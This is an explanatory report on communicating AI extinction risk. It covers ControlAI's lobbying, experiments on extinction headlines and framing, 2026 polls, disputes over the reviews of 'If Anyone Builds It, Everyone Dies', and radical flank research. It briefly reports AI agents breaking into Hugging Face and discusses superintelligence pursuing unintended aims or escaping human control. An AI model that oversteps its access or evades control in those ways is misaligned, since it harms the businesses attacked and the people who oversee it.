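One reader of Alfour's essay was unimpressed that, by their count, only 35 of the 112 supporters at that time were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. The reader looked up five of them and found just one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. A parliamentary motion that February had attracted 33 MPs, so the reader suspected that almost any statement against AI could find about that many. Another commenter thought politicians could sign a vague statement without changing their minds about the danger, but would have to change them to pass a law that stops companies making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that he wanted to show that experts had wrongly told him politicians couldn't hear about extinction. He said he hadn't written an evaluation of ControlAI.

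The evidence supports him on that narrower point, whether or not the signatories stay interested in the subject. It is a much weaker guide to how politicians in general respond. Lawmakers who answer a cold email about superintelligence are probably more curious about the subject than those who delete it, and ControlAI's published accounts don't give the number who never replied. The campaign has also mostly reached backbenchers. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies over roughly the same period, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. Some people soften their language to keep access to ministers, but almost nobody has tested blunt language on that group.

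ControlAI's campaigners speak plainly about extinction, but they also rely on other people's standing. García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get because signing felt risky. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Alfour says the document he shows politicians most often is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which has eminent signatories.

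García Martínez also credits events beyond ControlAI's influence. Sexualised deepfakes made some lawmakers doubt that existing law was adequate, and the speed of AI development made the subject feel immediate. ControlAI had itself campaigned on deepfakes before it raised the money to concentrate on extinction. Habryka called that campaign misleading because he thought it exaggerated the harm. Alfour disputed this, though he agreed that such campaigns were less effective than talking about extinction directly.

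Signatures have since led to some legislative proposals. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Miotti, who works for ControlAI, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties. Miotti called it the first such bill in the world. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked this bill and a similar one in the United States to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Neither country has passed a ban.

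### What extinction headlines do to readers

A politician in a briefing can ask questions for half an hour, but most of the public will see the claim in a headline. Researchers have tested how people respond to such headlines, using much larger samples.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction reduce concern about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Critics of the AI safety community often claim that they do, which gives advocates another reason to keep quiet about extinction. The three experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions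 about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much extinction headlines changed these ratings on average. The P-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers usually treat a result as more than chance when its adjusted P-value is below 0.05.

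| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
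| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. The one sign of a reduction came from the second experiment, in which participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

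So advocates probably don't need to avoid talking about extinction for fear of distracting the public from present harms. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether such talk diverts money, expertise or regulators' time. The experiments also compared different topics rather than blunt and hedged versions of the same warning.

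### Is extinction the wrong first sentence?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause extinction but argue that campaigners who want a mass movement should lead with jobs and children instead. They give three psychological reasons. People who are reminded of death tend to reject the message and cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic to them. Finally, people remember information best when they can relate it to their own lives, which is difficult with a kind of disaster that has never happened.

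None of this evidence came from studies of AI warnings, and nuclear war looks like a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, made the public pay more attention to nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that audiences already knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many remembered cities burning in the Second World War.

They also tested messages directly on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, closely followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, but they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

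This method ranks the themes against each other, so one has to come last even if all six make people more worried. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy extinction message could have done the same to the extinction theme. The result is good evidence that those extinction messages were less compelling than the ones about jobs, but it only weakly supports the claim that people ignore extinction.

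A British trial that Social Change Lab reported in March 2026 reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the resulting index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

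These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, who measured what people believe. A reader can become more worried about extinction and still sign a petition about a data centre first, because the data centre is nearby and a council can refuse it. García Martínez met the same problem in Parliament when a lawmaker interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical steps much earlier in these conversations.

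*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than stories built on statistics. Extinction is hard to present through an identifiable victim because everyone would be a victim.

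Longer exposure may produce stronger views, though the evidence comes from people who chose to attend an event on the subject and are hardly typical of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended a Harvard talk and two-sided discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity.

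An advocate who wants petition signatures therefore has some reason to start with jobs or children, but the experiments don't support leaving out extinction altogether. They also don't test Soares's claim that listeners notice evasion. To test that, researchers would have to have the same speaker present the same facts to two groups, soften the warning for one, and ask both how much they trusted the speaker.

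### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but how worried they seemed depended on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. The share who were "more concerned than excited" was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Pew ran the 2026 survey in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned.

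Concern has risen more clearly in polls that ask about harm. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

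In September, after Coxon's warning, pollsters asked about human survival itself. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% saw a moderate risk. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Some of the gap may exist because people can be concerned about a possible threat without considering the risk moderate.

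Support for stopping AI depends even more on the wording. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue unabated. A day later, CBS News and YouGov began interviewing 2,051 adults, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, partly because they thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. Both CBS and Quinnipiac also found more worry about people using AI to hurt others than about AI acting on its own, so advocates who talk about misuse are addressing the more common fear.

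### Who or what changed people's minds

The timing of shifts in public opinion doesn't fit well with the idea that either plain or softer warnings drove concern about AI. Supporters of plain speech can point out that concern rose after the book, ControlAI's campaign and Coxon's post, but supporters of softer language can reply that other advocates were talking about jobs and children while it rose. Prominent people have warned about extinction since 2023, yet Pew's measure barely moved between then and mid-2026. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years before they worsened. If either style of warning drove opinion, its effect was slow or other influences hid it.

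Worry about jobs is an obvious rival explanation. In the March poll that Birnbaum reported, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year before. CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects, though general dislike of AI could be causing the fear about jobs. People can worry about AI without having heard of superintelligence, because they also encounter it in schools, at work and through plans for nearby data centres. In the same March poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

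Some company leaders also speak softly about one danger and bluntly about another, which makes it harder to tell which kind of language raises public concern. Dario Amodei advised people to avoid doomerism, but early in 2026 he warned that AI would cause an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. If a voter became anxious after hearing him, the cause might be his moderate language about extinction or his plain language about unemployment.

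The days after Coxon's post come closest to a natural experiment, since products and job prospects change little in a week. AI's importance to voters jumped that week in David Shor's polling, which suggests that a blunt warning can have a large and sudden effect. Politicians reacted just as fast. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher," the policy adviser Sam Silverman said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. His explanation is close to Alfour's diagnosis.

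But Coxon and Hubinger were insiders, and they spoke two months after AI agents had attacked a real business, Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that extinction fails as a message because people have nothing to compare it with, and the attack gave them a comparison. A campaigner who had used Coxon's words a year earlier might have had no effect.

Cruz's reaction shows how much of a warning can be lost by the time it reaches legislation. Early in 2025 he had asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, about "killer robots annihilating humanity". In September 2026 he told a television audience, "This is scary stuff." The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* reported that he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". The bill he hoped to advance with Senator Amy Klobuchar was aimed at nuclear and biological threats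 that AI makes possible, the subject Soares had complained of hearing about at dinner.

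## Public criticism among allies: the reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, show how allies responded to a blunt warning about extinction, whereas experiments with headlines measure how strangers respond. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who also feared that AI could end in catastrophe. Other members of the AI safety community then accused these reviewers of hiding how much they agreed with the book. Both sides argued in public about the same text, so their reasons are unusually easy to compare.

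### The claim and the demand

The book's title shortens the claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The authors added, "We are not exaggerating for effect." MIRI (2025) quoted the claim in full in its December appeal for donations.

Their argument starts from how companies make modern AI. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the system will have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children and ended up with people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence could likewise have aims that nobody intended, and that it would use the Earth's resources to pursue those aims, which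 could kill people even if it didn't hate them.

Raymond Arnold pointed out in *The title is reasonable* (2025), a LessWrong post, that the book's claim is narrower than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, and they see some hope in narrow systems built for medical research. Someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better by the time they build a superintelligence isn't strictly contradicting them. They also don't claim complete certainty. In their online notes, they compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who has picked up poison. Commenters cited in Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* put Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of humanity's chances at roughly 0.5% to 2%.

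Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty that stops progress towards superintelligence, probably for decades. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies now use tens of thousands to train a leading model. The treaty would also ban research into training AI more efficiently, because it would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. If a country refused to comply, the others would destroy its data centres as a last resort, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation.

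### What worried reviewers objected to

Several reviewers thought the danger was serious but the authors were far too confident about it. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, puts existential risk from AI at somewhere between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, although he had praised the book in advance, according to *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, commented under Arnold's post that it was highly defensible to put the risk above 20%, but not to put it above 98%. He was sad that the authors had chosen to defend the higher figure, because a thoughtful reader would find it easy to attack.

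In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris mainly objected that Yudkowsky and Soares often moved from a conditional claim, which he had sympathy for, to the unqualified claim in their title. The conditional claim is about a superintelligence built in a world like today's. By the time anyone can build one, researchers may have spent years with fairly powerful AI systems, watched them misbehave and used them to do safety research. To justify the title, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that none of this would help much, and Shlegeris thought they barely tried. He would have backed a weaker thesis, that humanity's survival is very uncertain and that AI developers should have to show an extremely low risk of extinction.

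Clara Collier made a related objection in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk. She argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, she wrote, people will have several chances to learn from AI systems that go wrong. She also accused the two of failing to learn from events. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design AI by hand, and concluded that its values would be alien. Companies now train AI on human writing, but he still reaches the same conclusion.

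Mowshowitz answered in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap, and that even the AI in the book's fictional takeover doesn't make one. Yudkowsky had told Collier much the same about a draft of her review, but she stood by her reading. Alexander, by contrast, thought the fictional takeover relied on an invented technique that let one AI turn dangerous all at once, which made it read like overdramatic science fiction.

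The reviewers disliked the book's proposed remedy for different reasons. MacAskill thought a ban very unlikely and possibly harmful, since stopping the leading companies would give the others time to catch up. He also thought it distracted from more practical measures. Alexander considered the plan ordinary arms control, but wanted fewer pages on inspecting chips and more on how to get governments to agree. Shlegeris advised readers to skip the last part. Collier argued that readers can't welcome the warning and ignore the details, because limits on chips make sense only if the book's account of how the danger will arrive is correct.

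Reviewers disagreed about the style. Transformer's reviewer found the book a chore to read. Kelsey Piper, who reviewed it for The Argument, thought the first half was weaker than the second, while Timothy Lee, who rejects the central arguments, liked the opening chapters best. Such mixed reactions from experienced readers are a poor guide to how the public would find the prose.

The reviewers' verdicts were more favorable than their objections suggest. Shlegeris called the first two parts the best available introduction to the danger for general readers, and he and Alexander recommended the book to that audience. MacAskill praised the authors for saying plainly what they believed. Collier, who says she seriously worries about superintelligence, recommended Yudkowsky's old blog posts to newcomers instead of the book.

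The criticism closest to distancing came from Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. In a Twitter thread he called the evidence for imminent existential risk "far from airtight" and distinguished confidence based on evidence from confident delivery. Mowshowitz accused him of protecting effective altruism's respectability. That is a hostile reading of his motives, but Robinson was at least partly objecting to how the authors came across.

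### The complaint against the reviewers

Arnold was annoyed by people who treated the title as a breach of good conduct. He denied that Yudkowsky and Soares had exaggerated, since they had said the same thing for years and plainly believed it. He saw no obvious mistakes in their reasoning that would make such confidence irresponsible. His own estimates were lower. If somebody built superintelligence under the book's conditions, he put the chance that everyone would die at 60% and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at 80%. He had more sympathy for people who regretted that the most extreme view gets the most attention, and he encouraged them to publish their own views.

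Arnold imagined a 1950s book called *Nuclear War Would Kill Us All*, whose title would have been wrong because some people would probably survive. He thought researchers who corrected the science would be doing useful work, but anyone who criticised the authors over the title would be a pedant, since civilisation would still be in ruins. He ended by asking readers to disagree where it mattered, but not to "awkwardly distance" themselves because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* didn't say exactly what they would have said. He added that the nuances mattered and that he had written this at five in the morning.

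Another writer responded to the reviews. The writer had once ridden a motorcycle for a year, at a risk of death of about 1 in 800, and had sailed across an ocean at a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Almost everyone the writer knew who worked on AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. That is about the risk of dying from 41 years on the motorcycle, but the AI risk falls on everyone. The writer was disappointed that people with such estimates would devote a review to the book's faults without first saying that the situation was insane. The writer's model was the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China openly recorded their disagreements but built on what they shared.

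One commenter who supported the book wanted critics to insert a reminder every few paragraphs that they had far more in common with Yudkowsky and Soares than with Meta's lobbyists. The writer Aella, another supporter, whom Mowshowitz describes as biased, compared the reviewers to scientists who respond to a warning about an asteroid by complaining that it is moving 20% slower than the warning said.

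### How a critical review could mislead

A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone might spend nine-tenths of a review on the faults of a book that puts the chance near 98%. Colleagues would know that the reviewer is worried, so they would read the review as an argument about whether the chance is 20% or 98%. A newcomer is more likely to be wondering whether there is any danger at all, and might reasonably conclude from so much criticism from an expert that the danger is exaggerated.

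An example with invented numbers shows the newcomer's error. Suppose the newcomer at first thinks the reviewer is as likely to be worried as not, and expects 20% of worried experts and 80% of unworried ones to write mostly critical reviews. After reading one, the newcomer puts the chance that the reviewer is worried at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. But if 60% of worried experts write such reviews, because they take the danger for granted and find the disagreements more interesting, the chance is actually 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. The reviewer could prevent this error without withdrawing any criticism by stating their own estimate of the danger near the top of the review.

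The best evidence that this happens is a misunderstanding between two insiders. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, read a short review that MacAskill had posted on Twitter and concluded that MacAskill was more or less telling governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill replied that this wasn't his view. He wanted the world to have the option of slowing AI down, and thought the current situation was crazy. He admitted that he had worded one sentence poorly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his alarm didn't come through.

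Shlegeris blamed the reader, because MacAskill had written that the risk of an AI takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger had taken this for politeness, or for a way of showing that MacAskill wasn't a complete sceptic. He expected most of the review's readers, who may have numbered more than 100,000, to make a similar mistake, but nobody asked them. Bensinger had his own reasons to misread the review, as he was defending his colleagues' book and remembered MacAskill as an optimist. Still, a reader who knew nothing about MacAskill would have found it even harder to guess what he left out.

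Other people also used the allies' criticism. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen linked to a selection of negative responses, including MacAskill's and Collier's, instead of reviewing the book himself. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted Collier's review to potential donors. But a mixed review can also attract readers. Someone who hadn't thought much about AI risk picked up the book because of Alexander's review, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*.

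The book would have been criticized even if allies had stayed silent. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. A scathing New York Times review complained that the book didn't define superintelligence, although it does so on page 4. Allies could at least have told the public which objections were compatible with being very worried about AI.

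### The critics' replies

Critics answered that their disagreements weren't minor. One argued that someone who sees a 30% chance of dystopia disagrees fundamentally with someone who is 98% certain of doom, and won't support the same measures. The critic is right about the measures, but the choice also depends on how much of the risk milder measures could remove. If better safety research and light regulation would cut a 30% risk to 10%, a ban lasting decades is justified only if removing the remaining 10 points outweighs its drawbacks. If they would cut a 98% risk only to 97%, there is little point in asking for anything less than a ban.

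MacAskill holds something like the first view. He wants people to pursue many easy measures at once, and fears that the book will draw them away from this work or persuade them that the cause is hopeless. He recalled talking to someone who took the danger very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's earlier article in Time was largely to blame. This is only one anecdote, and its cause is a guess, but it describes a real harm of letting a radical ally speak for everyone.

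People who disagree about policy can still share a sense of alarm. Nanda thought a 20% risk was enough to support many of the book's practical conclusions. A commenter who was less pessimistic than MIRI argued that someone who puts the risk at 5% or 20% should raise the alarm perhaps three-quarters as loudly as MIRI, not one-fifth as loudly.

Another reply was that the request was one-sided. Its supporters asked critics to stress what they shared with the authors, who had themselves chosen a title that many allies couldn't honestly endorse. One critic remarked that building around areas of agreement would be a good reason to call the book something else. He later withdrew the comparison between choosing a title and reviewing the book, accepting that what people say unprompted differs from what they say in response to someone else. But he still disliked the pressure on critics, which came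 without any acknowledgement that it was one-sided.

Arnold agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately not written a book for the whole community to rally behind, so he didn't think allies had failed a duty by not rallying. He had himself asked whether a milder title would have served better, and answered "maybe". His argument against a milder title was that the two had already spent about eight years toning themselves down because others thought them bad at public relations. From their point of view, the only result was that OpenAI co-opted effective altruism and started a race. They also hoped that saying exactly what they believed would earn them a reputation for candour.

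The critics could also claim a reputation for saying what they think. Collier wrote that she cares more about whether the book's arguments are solid than about whether it raises awareness. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Piper wrote that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. People listen to safety researchers partly because they expect them to report what they think even when it hurts their own side. If reviewers held back their doubts to help the cause, readers would have reason to trust their praise less.

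After a reader accused him of wanting to sacrifice the truth, the commenter who had asked for constant reminders replied that reviewers can be honest and still choose what to put first. A reviewer can say many true things about what a book gets wrong and what it gets right, and has to choose the proportion. One LessWrong commenter said he chooses it by audience. He argues to people who fear AI that imperfect safety plans have a decent chance of working, and to people who merely find AI exciting that it is insanely dangerous. With both groups, he adds a little of the opposite view so that they won't dismiss him as a member of the wrong tribe. He accepted that writing for a broad audience calls for more attention to the shared ground.

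Open argument also clarified the book's thesis. A commenter pointed out to Arnold that the authors mean their claim to cover a future in which companies hand safety research to AI systems only slightly smarter than people. Such a future might look very different from today's, so critics who expected it to go well did disagree with the book. Arnold granted that this was a reasonable kind of disagreement and said he would add it to his post. If the critics had discussed only where they agreed with the authors, he might have kept believing that many of them didn't really disagree.

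In the discussion of the review of the reviews, Soares wrote that discouraging people from mentioning their disagreements would be "silly", and that not having helped to write the book was a perfectly good reason not to rally behind it. He worried that when an expert says "I disagree", meaning that some technical plan has a fair chance of working, onlookers think the expert is denying that the race to superintelligence is reckless. He asked people with large audiences to guard against this misunderstanding, and said he would try to put the important points of agreement first when he commented on other people's work. He also offered to join forces with anyone who thought the race should stop, whatever odds they gave to solving alignment.

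### How far the book reached

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on the hardcover list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI reported that the authors' interviews and appearances had drawn millions of views, and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI gave no sales figure, but said that promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned. It thought it was too early to assess the effect with confidence, and wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

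Shlegeris came to think that the book had done little to change public opinion compared with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI's near future published online in April 2025. He had supported MIRI's publicity because it might attract enormous attention. After the book did less well than he had thought possible, he was less sure that this benefit outweighed what he saw as the harm of making Yudkowsky more influential. He wasn't confident in this view, and said he wouldn't have shared it if Yudkowsky's behaviour hadn't recently angered him. A MIRI employee who replied agreed that *AI 2027* had made the bigger visible difference so far, but expected the book to have more effect later, as people kept buying it and universities assigned it.

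The comparison is rough, because *AI 2027* was free and came out five months earlier, and nobody surveyed the readers of either work. Alexander helped with *AI 2027*, which, like the book, was an alarming account from within the community. Counting readers can also miss the ones who matter most, such as Greg Casar, a member of the House whom the book convinced.

This record does not show whether the critical reviews reduced the book's readership or the public's concern. Many of them appeared on blogs and forums whose readers already knew the arguments, and no one tested how reading one changed a newcomer's view of the danger. The book's place on the bestseller list doesn't settle the question, since kinder reviews might have lifted it higher, or attracted less attention than a public quarrel. The harm that Arnold and others feared is plausible, and Bensinger's mistake makes it more so, but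 Arnold and the others inferred it from how reviewers wrote, without evidence of what the public believed afterwards.

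## How radicals change support for moderates: theory and experiments

Advocates who distance themselves from Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume that radical allies hurt moderates. Scholars of social movements have debated this for about fifty years, and some of their evidence suggests that radicals can help moderates. In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman wrote about the "radical flank" of the women's movement, revolutionary groups that could make other feminists appear respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined the term "radical flank effect" while studying the American civil rights movement. He argued that the turmoil Black militants created had helped the mainstream organisations, whose income grew as militancy spread, although many people thought the militants had only provoked a white backlash.

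Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* defines the effect as any help or harm that radicals' actions do to the reputation or effectiveness of more moderate groups. He says a group's radicalism depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to the outside audiences that matter. PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking, might therefore look radical to a government minister but moderate to someone who has just read about Stop AI.

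### Five ways radicals affect moderates

People judge groups by comparison, so a group that lobbies parliament looks more reasonable beside one that throws stones, even if the lobbyists haven't changed. Companies can benefit from this contrast effect too. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that humans were changing the climate, it looked moderate partly because ExxonMobil rejected the idea. Distancing should strengthen the contrast because it shows the audience that there are two groups to compare.

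Contamination, or guilt by association, works in the opposite direction. The activist group Extinction Rebellion once disrupted a train station in a mainly working-class area at rush hour, and videos showed its members being dragged off trains and lashing out at the public. According to an article in Waging Nonviolence (2022), this probably hurt the group's goals. It may also have hurt the whole British climate movement by making climate activists look privileged and middle-class. Other environmentalists could limit such damage by distancing themselves from the protest, but only among people who hear them do it, and a press release usually reaches fewer people than a video of a fight.

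Radicals can also cause trouble that someone in authority wants to end, and the easiest way may be to give the moderates something. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supplies chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the milder Environmental Defense Fund for help. The political scientist Devashree Gupta modeled this kind of bargaining as a simple game. Moderates choose whether to clearly distance themselves from the radicals, and then the authorities choose whether to make concessions. If the authorities refuse, the result depends on their strength.

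| | Authorities make concessions | Strong authorities refuse | Weak authorities refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates set themselves apart | Moderates gain, radicals lose | Both lose | Radicals gain, moderates lose |
| Moderates don't set themselves apart | Both gain | Both lose | Both gain |

The moderates do no better in any column by setting themselves apart, and they do worse when weak authorities refuse to bargain. So in Gupta's game, distancing helps the moderates only if it makes the authorities more willing to concede. It may well do so, since a government can make a deal with moderates without seeming to reward people who block roads. But distancing can also weaken the pressure for a deal, if it shrinks the radical group or convinces officials that the moderates will settle for very little. In a guide for citizen campaigners, Charles Dobson wrote that moderates have to denounce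 extremists, and that the most astute will also quietly encourage "responsible extremism". Anyone caught doing both would look dishonest, which is a serious risk for researchers who depend on a reputation for candour.

Radicals also attract attention. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab wrote in Big Issue that Google searches for phrases such as "climate emergency" rose by 2,000% in 2019, with spikes around major acts of civil disobedience. Huge school strikes also took place that year, so disruptive protests can't explain the whole rise. The attention may also go to the tactic instead of the cause. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, German media coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, dealt mainly with extremism and crime, while coverage of Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement, usually dealt with its demands. Moderates who condemn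 a radical tactic may prolong the argument about it. The Hamburg article suggests that groups should stress the messages they share, so that moderates can turn the attention radicals attract into a constructive conversation.

The slowest route is a shift of the Overton window. If radicals keep demanding something drastic, people may get used to it and start to think of a milder version as ordinary. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites Schifeling and Hoffman's finding that a radical campaign against fossil fuels positively influenced how the media framed the climate debate. Moderates can condemn vandalism and still leave room for the vandals' demand, but if they call the demand absurd, they help keep it out of respectable discussion.

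### Radical tactics and radical demands

Matthew Feinberg of the University of Toronto and Robb Willer of Stanford helped run the best-known experiments on both sides of the question. With Chloe Kovacheff, they reported six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They preregistered three, recording their plans before collecting the data. The experiments covered movements such as those for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less if its members used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less.

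Those results concern support for the protesters' own movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how one group's radicalism affects support for a moderate group in the same movement by describing both groups to each participant. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. The group either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics: it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

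A preregistered second experiment with 1,656 people applied the design to climate change. The first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one year. Its members either marched or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the second, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents. The moderate groups in these descriptions never mentioned the radicals, so they gained from the contrast without distancing themselves.

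Radical demands made no clear difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment, though in the first they led participants to identify with it more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what a group has done more than what it says it wants. The gap between radical and moderate was also smaller for demands than for tactics. In the climate experiment, participants rated ending fossil fuels within a year as 26 points more radical than phasing them out over 15, but rated stone-throwing and vandalism as 46 points more radical than marching. A more shocking demand might have produced more contrast. The result suggests that people who peacefully ask for something drastic do little to help or hurt moderates, and many of those called radical in AI safety fit that description.

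Contrast and contamination can affect the same people at once. In the climate experiment, participants who had read about radical tactics expected other people to approve more of the moderate group, and those who expected this supported the group more themselves. When Simpson and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. They took this as a sign that participants were partly judging the moderates by what the radicals had done.

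### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Participants in these experiments read about two invented groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that this may favour contrast, since people who learn about the groups weeks apart may be more likely to blur them together. Social Change Lab's researchers therefore studied real groups. In November 2022, the protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Before and after the campaign, the researchers ran nationally representative surveys, with 1,415 respondents, about Just Stop Oil and the much more moderate Friends of the Earth.

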